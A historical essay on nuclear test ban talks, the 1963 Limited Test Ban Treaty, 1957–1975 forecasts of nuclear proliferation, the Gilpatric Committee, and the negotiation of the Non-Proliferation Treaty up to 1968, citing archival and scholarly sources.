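In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts would detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But in January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that new American tests put the threshold nearer twenty kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the question. It had some reason to be suspicious, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet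 Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

If instruments could not show whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear test, inspectors would have to visit the site. In the early 1960s the Americans usually asked for 20 inspections a year, to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. If Moscow had hidden five tests among them and the inspectors had chosen sites at random, 20 visits would have found at least one test about 68 per cent of the time, eight visits about 35 per cent, and the three that Moscow sometimes offered about 14 per cent.

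In practice inspectors would do better, because intelligence would point them to suspicious places. Even a risk of detection well short of certainty might deter a government from cheating. For this reason Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, was willing to accept an imperfect system, though conservative Republicans in the Senate were not. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower saw getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union as a benefit in itself. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

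By February 1959 Douglas Dillon of the State Department was telling the White House that the Russians would not sign an acceptable treaty and that propaganda "has now moved into the ascendency". McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, argues that the moratorium began because neither side was sure it would lose by stopping tests, and cheating looked hard to hide. When those beliefs changed, each government concentrated on making the other take the blame. This explains the collapse well, but the two sides came close to a deal before that. In spring 1960 they agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be paused. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the remaining issues broke up.

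Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and Kennedy followed two weeks later. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

### The treaty of August 1963

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. That December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing the Americans would accept about that number. He had already persuaded his colleagues to make the concession, and he felt cheated when Kennedy's negotiators wanted eight to ten.

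Kennedy used Cousins, the SANE leader, as a go-between. Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev in April 1963 and persuaded him that the quarrel was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and drafted material for it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, announcing new talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

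On 2 July Khrushchev dropped his demand for a complete ban and accepted one that left out underground tests. He also withdrew his offer of inspections, and when the American envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow, Khrushchev would not allow even one. The negotiators agreed in ten days on a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border of the country that carried them out. The three governments signed on 5 August.

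The treaty allowed underground tests to continue, partly because banning them would have required inspectors and partly because many powerful people in Washington wanted them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The superpowers went on testing underground for three decades, so the treaty did very little to slow the growth and improvement of their arsenals.

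### What it did to would-be nuclear states

Kennedy wanted the ban partly to limit the number of nuclear states. He gave his forecast of fifteen to twenty-five such states while arguing for the ban (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). In February 1963 the Pentagon had studied how far a ban would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state would want to test its first bomb, and a ban would expose it to detection and international pressure. Soviet diplomats had used the same argument in the mid-1950s, and Washington suspected that Moscow wanted an easy way to hold back West Germany and to resist Chinese requests for weapons.

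A ban that exempted underground tests was much weaker than a complete ban. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had warned in 1959 that any permitted testing would give new nuclear powers a loophole. Kennedy's advisers also knew this but believed the ban "was worth a try". Underground tests cost more and took more engineering, which might deter a poor country but not a determined one.

The treaty's main target was China. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion and argued that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Mao's government refused to sign the treaty, which it saw, largely correctly, as an attempt to isolate China. It tested its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964. France, which already had the bomb, also refused to sign. Both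 governments called it hypocritical for countries that had finished hundreds of tests to forbid them to others. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Most other governments did sign, and the treaty now has 125 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists six potential nuclear states among the signatories: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Four of these later got nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested underground, as the treaty allowed, and neither Israel nor South Africa ever acknowledged a test. Some bombs do not need one, and the United States had dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. The treaty may have added to the cost and political risk of a weapons programme, but there is no clear case of a country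 giving one up because of it.

### Did protest move governments?

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, makes the strongest claim for its influence. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, an account of a talk he gave, reports his view that public opinion, driven by the movement, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons, including the 1958 moratorium and the 1963 treaty. At the same event, David Patterson, a former editor of the US government's published diplomatic records, replied that most leaders were fairly pragmatic and that the movement was one of several influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, remembered responding to campaigners every day but said officials had plenty of freedom and worked hard to shape public opinion themselves.

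The documents for 1958 partly support Wittner. Eisenhower and Dulles worried about public opinion even in private, where they had no reason to flatter protesters. Dulles told the president that opposition to American testing protected the Soviet Union from pressure to agree to anything else. But they mostly feared opinion abroad, and the mass organisations were new. SANE was nine months old and CND six when Eisenhower offered to stop testing. Widespread alarm about fallout since the Bravo test probably mattered more than any one campaign.

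In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concludes that protest pushed a test ban to the top of the agenda, where Eisenhower would rather have put Atoms for Peace. Protesters had little influence on the details once serious talks began, but they could help again when the Senate had to vote. Cousins organised the public campaign for ratification in 1963. Knopf's earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

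Protest does not explain the timing of the treaty, though. It did not stop either superpower from resuming tests in 1961. The United States offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union refused each time, so a treaty became possible in July 1963 because the Soviet position changed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank sceptical of the disarmament movement, points out that disarmament activism affects democracies far more than dictatorships. Khrushchev could use protest in the West to put pressure on Western governments while facing little protest at home.

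The missile crisis is the usual explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, and Kimball and Boese write that it left the American and Soviet governments eager to reduce tension. But he went on rejecting a limited ban for more than six months after the crisis. His quarrel with China came to a head in the same weeks as the Moscow talks, and Harriman thought he wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The crisis and the split with China together explain the treaty's timing better than either alone. Protest better explains why a ban on atmospheric tests was on offer.

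The treaty also weakened the movement that had campaigned for it. Once the fallout stopped, many people thought the danger had passed, and some activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Governments had less reason to finish negotiating a ban on all tests and did not agree on one until 1996.

### A norm against using nuclear weapons

The movement may have had a longer-lasting effect on whether governments thought they could use nuclear weapons at all. Tannenwald (2005) argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that a "nuclear taboo" has grown up since 1945, a widespread revulsion that makes even small battlefield uses practically unthinkable. She attributes it to a worldwide grassroots movement, Cold War politics, and the efforts of non-nuclear states to discredit the weapons. Soviet propaganda against the bomb, for example, served Soviet interests but also strengthened the idea that using it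 was illegitimate.

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, although neither enemy had any. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war. Tannenwald told SGI Quarterly that deterrence matters but cannot explain restraint where nobody could retaliate.

Korea is also the best evidence against giving the movement too much credit, because that war ended in 1953, before Bravo and before any of the mass organisations existed. The Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, a review of Tannenwald's later book, notes that Truman already saw the bomb as a weapon of last resort, and that Tannenwald traces the taboo's beginnings to his presidency. American leaders could also have held back from using the bomb for practical reasons, such as a lack of good targets, a small stockpile, the reaction of allies,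 or fear of setting a precedent. These reasons are hard to separate from a moral rule, because allies objected partly on moral grounds. Campaigners probably strengthened a reluctance that already existed and made it politically damaging to ignore.

This reluctance may also have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since governments have less reason to build a bomb they could hardly ever use. It probably had little effect on the states that most wanted one, because they mainly wanted to deter an attack on themselves, and for that an enemy only has to believe that they might use it.

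## 1957–1965: Forecasts of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

When Kennedy warned in March 1963 of a world with fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states, American officials had been making secret forecasts for six years. In April 1957 the State Department asked the CIA which countries might follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Officials called this the "fourth country problem" and, after France tested a bomb in February 1960, the "Nth country problem", since nobody knew how many more there would be.

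The CIA gave its forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, which it prepared with the other intelligence agencies. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the first ten years of these estimates, with commentary by the historian William Burr. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveys six decades of official and private forecasts, and *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the figures that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave Kennedy.

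### What the forecasters predicted

The longest lists of future nuclear states included countries based on whether they had the reactors, engineers and money to build a bomb. Predicting which of them would build one meant predicting what their governments would decide.

| Forecast | What it claimed | States named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, June 1957 | Within ten years "an increasing number of countries will obtain possession of nuclear weapons" | Able to build without help: Canada, France, Sweden. Less likely or later: West Germany, a joint European project, Japan | France tested in 1960. The others never built a bomb. China and Israel, which analysts thought would need major foreign help, got such help and had weapons by about 1967 |
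| Intelligence estimate, July 1958 | Judgements on each country, with no overall number | France close to a test; China probably at work; Sweden in some circumstances; Israel if it obtained the materials | All but Sweden got the bomb |
| Intelligence estimate, September 1960 | Years each country would need | Sweden 7–8, West Germany 6–8, a joint European project 3–6; a Chinese test possible in 1962–64 | China tested in October 1964. The others never built a bomb |
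| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years; fourteen more lacked skilled people or money | The twelve: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | France had just tested and China did so in 1964. India tested in 1974. Of the other fourteen, only South Africa built a bomb |
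| Intelligence estimate, September 1961 | "Likely" candidates over ten years, outside the Communist countries | France, India, Israel, Japan, Sweden, West Germany, groups of European states | Israel had weapons by about 1967, and India tested in 1974 |
| McNamara's memorandum, February 1963 | Eight new states might have the bomb by 1973, and many more after that | Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden | China and Israel by 1973, India in 1974, South Africa in the 1980s. The other four never did |
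| Kennedy's press conference, 21 March 1963 | In the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" | None | Seven had tested a device or were presumed armed at the end of 1979 |
| Intelligence estimate, June 1963 | "There will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years" | Able: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany. Expected to try: China and Israel | China and Israel got the bomb. India tested eleven months after the ten years ended |

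The last estimate in the table, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), is the most accurate, although it came only three months after Kennedy's warning. The agency released a fuller text in early 2026. Its analysts thought that only China had started a weapons programme. They expected Israel to try for a bomb within several years unless outsiders stopped it, and the other six countries on their list to keep their programmes peaceful.

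These analysts thought that the bomb was becoming easier to get. They calculated that a country with a good industrial base would need to spend $140–180 million up to its first test, and $20–30 million a year after that, to make one or two small weapons a year. They estimated that Canada could test a device one or two years after deciding to, Israel and Sweden in two or three, India and West Germany in four or five, and Italy and Japan in five or six. They warned that many countries would soon be close enough to a bomb for the number of nuclear states to rise quickly if restraints failed.

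The private study by the National Planning Association, an American research organisation, compared countries by industry, technology and resources. It listed twenty-six countries in three groups, and four of the twenty-six, including France, eventually had the bomb. Israel was not on the list, although it was already building the Dimona reactor that would supply its plutonium. None of the lists in the table includes Pakistan or North Korea.

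### How eight became twenty-five

In a memorandum of 12 February 1963, McNamara assessed how a test ban would affect the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected the cost of a bomb to fall by "a factor of 2 to 5 times", which would put one within reach of more countries. Lavoy reproduces his table of nineteen countries, which includes a column for motivation. McNamara rated motivation "high" only in France and China, "moderate to high" in Israel and Egypt, "moderate" in West Germany, "low" in India and "very low" in Japan, though he noted that India's and Japan's depended on China.

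The memorandum is not quite consistent. South Africa is one of the eight possible new states but is missing from the table, which lists Australia's motivation as low and the time it would need as "unclear". Lavoy, who could read only a censored copy of the June estimate, presumed its eight countries were the same as McNamara's. The released text lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

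Lavoy writes that Kennedy based his public warning on this memorandum. But eight new states would have made twelve, fewer than the lowest of Kennedy's three numbers. He may have been counting the many more that McNamara expected later, or all nineteen countries in the table, which include France and make twenty-two with the three older nuclear powers. The memorandum cannot be the only source, because Kennedy had used similar numbers in a televised debate in October 1960, when he said that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only China became a nuclear state between the debate and the end of 1964.

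Kennedy's warning was also conditional. At the same press conference he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful" in the test ban talks. The number became famous without that condition. Kennedy also had a treaty to promote and, as Yusuf points out, he left out McNamara's distinction between countries that wanted a bomb and those that did not.

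### The Nth Country experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how hard it was to design a bomb. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only published, unclassified information. Two or three of them worked on it until 1967, when the laboratory's weapons experts judged the design credible. The government kept the project secret for decades and then released a heavily censored summary.

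Readers of the summary have mostly taken the experiment to show that any country with a few good physicists could design a bomb, so keeping designs secret gives little protection. That fits the Manhattan Project's budget, most of which went to making fissile material. But the physicists produced a design on paper and did not have to make that material, or build and test a weapon. The experiment added to the evidence that many countries could build a bomb if they had the material, but it could not show which of them wanted one.

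### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, was not a great surprise. In June 1963 analysts had judged a test most likely in late 1964 or later, although they expected a plutonium bomb and China used highly enriched uranium. Washington worried more about the political effect. China was poor and had lost Soviet help several years earlier, so other poor countries might conclude that they could build a bomb too. India and Japan also now had a nuclear-armed neighbour.

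The intelligence agencies finished a new estimate five days after the test. According to the Wilson Center, the analysts thought India was the only new state likely to develop nuclear weapons and still did not expect widespread proliferation. They put the chance that India would decide to build them within a few years at better than even. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* reports that the analysts considered a Japanese or West German bomb unlikely, in Japan's case partly because of domestic opposition. Their main mistake was to conclude that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build nuclear weapons. In December the CIA wrote that Israel had probably decided against it.

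President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, to advise him on how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It reported to him in January 1965.

The committee had to choose between accepting some new nuclear states, carrying on as before, and trying much harder to prevent them. Some officials seriously considered accepting them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said in a meeting that he could imagine situations in which an Indian or Japanese bomb might be desirable to balance China's. The committee's members disagreed at first but eventually agreed unanimously that the United States should try to prevent any further spread. They argued that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off "a chain reaction of similar decisions" in countries such as Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and that West Germany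 could not then be expected to hold back. Without stronger action, they wrote, the number of countries with weapons programmes would grow at an increasing rate, "possibly beginning within a matter of months".

The committee was much gloomier than the intelligence analysts about the effects of proliferation as well as its extent. In June 1963 the analysts had thought that the likely new arsenals would not upset the balance of power and might even make hostile neighbours more careful. They worried mainly about local crises and about accidents, because safety devices were expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with". The committee expected American influence to shrink as the number of nuclear states grew, and it warned that small nuclear powers might one day be able to kill millions of Americans.

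It made several recommendations:

- Washington should seek the widest possible treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa.
- If India asked, the United States should be ready to promise action after a nuclear attack on it, in return for an Indian commitment not to acquire the bomb. India and Japan should also get help with scientific projects that offered prestige by other means.
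- Israel should be told that American assurances against being overrun by Egypt would end if it built a bomb.
- Officials should prepare economic penalties strong enough to reverse a government's decision to build nuclear weapons.
- The United States should limit its own arsenal too. The committee proposed talks with Moscow on a freeze and large cuts in missiles and bombers, with 30 per cent as an example, because it doubted that other countries would abstain indefinitely while the superpowers raced each other.

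The committee could not agree about West Germany. Washington had proposed a fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries, partly so that West Germans would feel less need for their own bomb. Some committee members thought something like this was essential. Others thought it would be enough to consult the Germans more on nuclear planning, and a third group wanted to emphasise German reunification, which the Germans could hardly expect to achieve if they had the bomb. Moscow objected to the fleet, so the committee advised Johnson not to let the treaty wait for it.

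Johnson did not adopt the report as policy. He kept it secret, and Rusk feared the consequences if it leaked. Historians disagree about how much the report mattered. Burr, in his commentary for the National Security Archive, calls it a milestone and mentions the historian Francis Gavin, who rates its influence highly. But he also notes that George Bunn, who helped negotiate the 1968 treaty, wrote a history of the treaty's origins without mentioning the committee. The report probably helped officials who already wanted a treaty. The United Nations had already called for such an agreement in 1961.

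The committee's prediction of a chain reaction was partly right. Pakistan followed India, although much more slowly than the committee feared. Israel built a bomb without waiting for India or Japan, while Egypt, Japan and West Germany never built one.

### Why the forecasts missed

Yusuf blames the early pessimism partly on forecasters mistakenly emphasising technology instead of intent. His best example is Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Canada was already a counterexample. It had reactors that made plutonium, and CIA analysts wrote in 1963 that it could easily start a weapons programme but had chosen not to.

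This explains Healey and the National Planning Association well, but it is less fair to the government's forecasters. McNamara rated each country's motivation. The CIA estimate of June 1963 said that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox also distinguished technical ability from political will in 1962. They listed ten countries that could build a bomb by 1971 and described the political mood in each. They called the mood "nuclear" in only two, China and West Germany, and thought West Germany was looking for an arrangement with its allies.

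Intentions were hard to judge even for American officials stationed in the country. The estimate of July 1958 treated Sweden as a strong candidate. When the American embassy in Stockholm sent Washington its response, the economics counsellor thought the analysts had exaggerated Sweden's potential, while the army attaché generally agreed with them. The attaché had some reason to, since the Swedish military wanted the bomb and was running secret research. By 1963 analysts had noticed that the Swedish government kept saying it was about to decide and then putting the decision off. Forecasters often treated a country close to having a bomb as if it were on its way to building one, and paid less attention to the possibility that it might stay close for decades without doing so.

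Analysts also had poor information about the governments that were trying hardest to get the bomb. In 1957 they did not know France had already made its basic decisions, and in 1964 they misjudged Israel. The forecasts therefore overestimated open countries with large civilian industries and underestimated at least one secretive country that was determined to build one.

After China's test the lists changed, but most remained too long. In January 1966 analysts named India as the only country likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years, which was a good forecast. That same year Beaton, who had been one of the optimists, suggested that eight more states might get the bomb between 1975 and 1985. Only one of them, South Africa, built an arsenal in those years. In 1975, a year after India's test, a CIA study listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear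 explosives: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, did so. Forecasters worried mostly about rich countries in the 1960s and poorer ones in the 1970s, but in both decades they expected the latest test to set off a series of others.

### Did the alarm prevent what it predicted?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in "Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?" (*Security Studies*, 2014) that fear of a nuclear cascade helped prevent one. In his account, China's test increased other countries' interest in the bomb, but fear of a chain reaction led the United States to work harder against proliferation. If he is right, the forecasts failed partly because people believed them and acted on them, so the number of predicted nuclear states that never appeared does not show that the forecasts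 were foolish.

Lavoy similarly writes that preventing proliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that the spread slowed considerably as a result. The timing fits, but he offers little evidence that the policy caused the slowdown, and the spread had never been fast. Only France and China tested a first bomb between 1953 and 1973.

Miller's argument is better supported, but if every warning that did not come true counts as a sign that it worked, no outcome could show that a warning was exaggerated. The claim needs to be tested on countries that were moving towards a bomb and turned back after outsiders pressured them or offered them incentives.

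In the June 1963 estimate, written before China's test and before the Gilpatric Committee met, analysts already thought that Canada, Italy and Japan were unlikely to build a bomb, mainly because of public opinion and domestic politics. The alarm of 1964 and 1965 therefore did little to keep Canada and Italy from building one. It might have helped to restrain Japan, because McNamara had thought that a Chinese bomb could change Japanese minds.

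West Germany is harder to classify. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the analysts thought its interest in a bomb would rise if it doubted that its allies would use nuclear weapons to defend it. Its restraint therefore depended partly on American policy, but the commitments involved were made several years before the 1963 forecasts. Governments had made them partly out of fear of a German bomb in particular, rather than fear that as many as twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons.

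American intelligence officials concluded in a September 1985 memorandum, which Lavoy quotes, that developing countries' incentives to build a bomb "have not been as strong as once thought", and that over the previous decade the costs of building one had risen and the expected gains had fallen. The first finding supports those who think the forecasters were too alarmed, and the second supports Miller. The officials did not estimate how much each had contributed.

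## 1958–1970: Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty that the Gilpatric Committee urged on Johnson in 1965 began with a proposal from Ireland. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to set up a committee to study the danger of more states getting nuclear weapons. He withdrew the proposal when the United States and most of its allies would not support it. In 1959 he proposed a resolution suggesting an international agreement. The Soviet Union abstained because the wording would have let the Americans keep nuclear weapons in allied countries. When he tried again in 1960, the United States abstained.

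On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a third version of Aiken's plan. Under it, states with nuclear weapons would not give others control of them or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make them or acquire control of them. The first two articles of the treaty follow this plan closely.

The vote was unanimous, but *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015), a draft paper based on American archives, shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised Washington to abstain because the resolution would interfere with nuclear sharing with allies. The government could vote for it because Aiken had asked nuclear states only to keep control of their weapons, which they could do while stationing them abroad. That November the State Department recommended voting against a Swedish resolution that raised the question of whether countries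 would refuse to host another state's weapons.

### The multilateral fleet

The United States had kept nuclear bombs in Europe since 1954, and in 1957 it offered its NATO allies a stockpile of warheads for use in a war. American guards would hold the warheads while allied forces trained to deliver them. The guard was loose, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Miller cites, concludes that allies had effective control of some weapons. This did not much trouble Eisenhower. In July 1959 he told his National Security Council that he could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having the bomb, but that the United States might give West Germany the information to build one.

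At the end of 1960 Eisenhower's government proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a NATO nuclear force under joint control. Planners later settled on 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several countries so that no government could take a ship for itself. Eisenhower hoped the force would one day belong to the Europeans alone. Kennedy kept the plan but insisted on an American veto over firing the missiles. He thought the fleet had little military value, and wanted it mainly to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence so that it would not build its own bomb.

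The Soviet government thought the fleet would bring a German bomb closer. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Rusk in August 1962 that Germany was "the number one problem". In February 1963 he warned that if the Americans spread nuclear weapons among their allies, the Soviet Union would arm friendly states in return. Both superpowers wanted a West Germany without nuclear weapons but disagreed about whether the fleet would help. Rusk expected that without it the Germans would seek a bomb alone or with France, but Gilpatric argued in December 1964 that West Germany depended too heavily on American protection to risk seeking one.

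Soviet negotiators would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet, so the talks made little progress until Washington gave it up. Johnson took the first step in December 1964, two months after China's test, when he told officials not to press the allies for a binding agreement. Both superpowers proposed draft treaties in the summer and autumn of 1965, but the American draft still allowed some kind of allied force.

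Miller attributes both this change and the wider American effort against proliferation to fear, after China's test, that one country after another would build the bomb. He writes that many officials had previously thought they could tolerate a friendly country's bomb because it would not lead others to build their own. A State Department paper from December 1964 argued that even a small chance of stopping the spread "may be worth a dozen MLFs". India then made the question urgent. In June 1966 McNamara wrote to Rusk that growing pressure for an Indian bomb was a reason to offer Moscow new treaty language, and Johnson made the same argument to the National Security Council two days later.

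These documents are good evidence of what persuaded McNamara and Johnson, but the fleet was also losing support for other reasons. Almost every European government opposed it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of American documents on the treaty. China's test may have hastened a decision to give up the fleet that Johnson would have had to make anyway.

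NATO replaced the fleet with the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which West German and other allied ministers could discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. McNamara told Johnson's security council in December 1966 that the group would "end talk of the Multilateral Force".

### What Articles I and II leave out

Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in New York in September 1966, and their negotiators soon had a tentative text for the first two articles. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The phrase covers alliances as well as countries, so it ruled out a jointly owned fleet. The negotiators included nothing about stationing weapons on an ally's territory, training its pilots or consulting it on plans.

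The Americans interpreted the omission as permission. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), assured the West German ambassador in January 1967 that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials also wanted to avoid drawing Soviet attention to weapons aimed at the Soviet bloc. American bombs remain in Europe today under this interpretation, although non-aligned governments have since argued that nuclear sharing violates the treaty.

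West Germany wanted more, and some of its politicians hoped that a future united Europe could inherit the British and French weapons. The United States told them that the treaty would allow this. In the same month, according to *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters* (1967), an ACDA record by its chief lawyer, George Bunn, Yuli Vorontsov of the Soviet embassy invited Bunn to lunch to ask about a newspaper story on German hopes for a European nuclear force.

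West Germany had made its 1954 promise not to build nuclear weapons only to its Western allies. The treaty would extend that promise to the Soviet Union without giving most Germans anything they wanted in return. An American background paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced Bonn's objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for good while Moscow still opposed German reunification.

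### Inspection and Euratom

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which they co-chaired. They left Article III, on inspection, blank.

Euratom already inspected its six members, and they saw no need for a second set of inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union had at first opposed an article on inspection, but it now insisted that the agency inspect Euratom. All six countries belonged to NATO, so without the agency, West Germany would have been inspected only by its allies.

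In November 1967 the Americans offered wording they had worked out with Euratom. Every non-nuclear state would have to reach an agreement with the agency, either individually or as part of a group. Euratom could keep its inspectors, provided the agency satisfied itself that nobody was diverting material. Vorontsov complained in December that the allies were getting special treatment and that senior people in Moscow saw the American position as an ultimatum. He also warned that the non-nuclear states were ganging up on both superpowers, which left a month or two to reach agreement.

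Non-nuclear states with large industries also complained that inspectors would visit their plants but not those of their American, British and Soviet competitors. Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the agency, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time.

The Soviet Union accepted the American wording in January 1968, and on the 18th the two governments presented a complete treaty. American officials concluded that Moscow "really want[ed]" it. They thought the Soviets had at first aimed to control West Germany, but that China's tests and the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 had given Moscow a broader interest in stopping the spread.

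### What other countries demanded

The Geneva committee also included eight neutral and non-aligned countries, among them India, Mexico, Sweden and Brazil. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted their principle that the treaty should contain an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The American and Soviet draft of August 1967 hardly met this standard, since it mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Over the next ten months other governments pressed for additions.

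| Article | What it requires or allows | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help non-nuclear states to make them | Ireland proposed the principle. The Soviet Union wanted to rule out the multilateral fleet |
| II | Non-nuclear states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Ireland and both superpowers. Moscow was thinking mainly of West Germany |
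| III | Non-nuclear states must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters may supply them only on that condition | The United States. Moscow insisted on including Euratom, whose members won the right to negotiate as a group |
| IV | Every member may develop peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so | Non-nuclear states. Mexico and other developing countries obtained stronger wording |
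| VI | Every member must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm | Mexico, backed by other non-aligned states |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice. After 25 years a conference would decide how long to extend the treaty | The superpowers took the exit clause from the test ban treaty. Italy and West Germany wanted the time limit |

The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any state that tested later could join only by giving up its weapons.

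Mexico's influence came partly from its recent success with a regional treaty. In April 1968, its president instructed its UN delegation to amend the text of the non-proliferation treaty so that more countries would support it, and to mediate with the dissenters, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968). American officials accepted that they needed to offer the non-nuclear states something. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* refer to those states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

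In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article that named the steps the nuclear powers should work towards, including an end to all tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. The superpowers agreed to an article but took out the list. Sweden then got them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date". Article VI therefore requires negotiations but no particular outcome, and it sets no deadline.

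Article X set the treaty's term at 25 years, a compromise between Washington, which wanted it to last for ever, and West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, who wanted a much shorter term. The five-yearly reviews in Article VIII may have eased some of the German worries, and Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty themselves. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected even to 25 years, because he could not know how the region would develop in that time.

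Before anyone had signed the treaty, officials noticed a gap left by Articles IV and X together. A State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally build enrichment or reprocessing plants, reach "nuclear pregnancy", leave the treaty and quickly make a bomb. He proposed that the United States keep up its commitments around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel they needed one.

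### Guarantees, and a treaty for Latin America

A country that agreed not to build nuclear weapons might still face an enemy that had them. India, which bordered nuclear-armed China, wanted firm protection against nuclear threats. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain proposed Security Council Resolution 255 and declared that they would seek immediate action by the Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. The Council adopted the resolution on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining.

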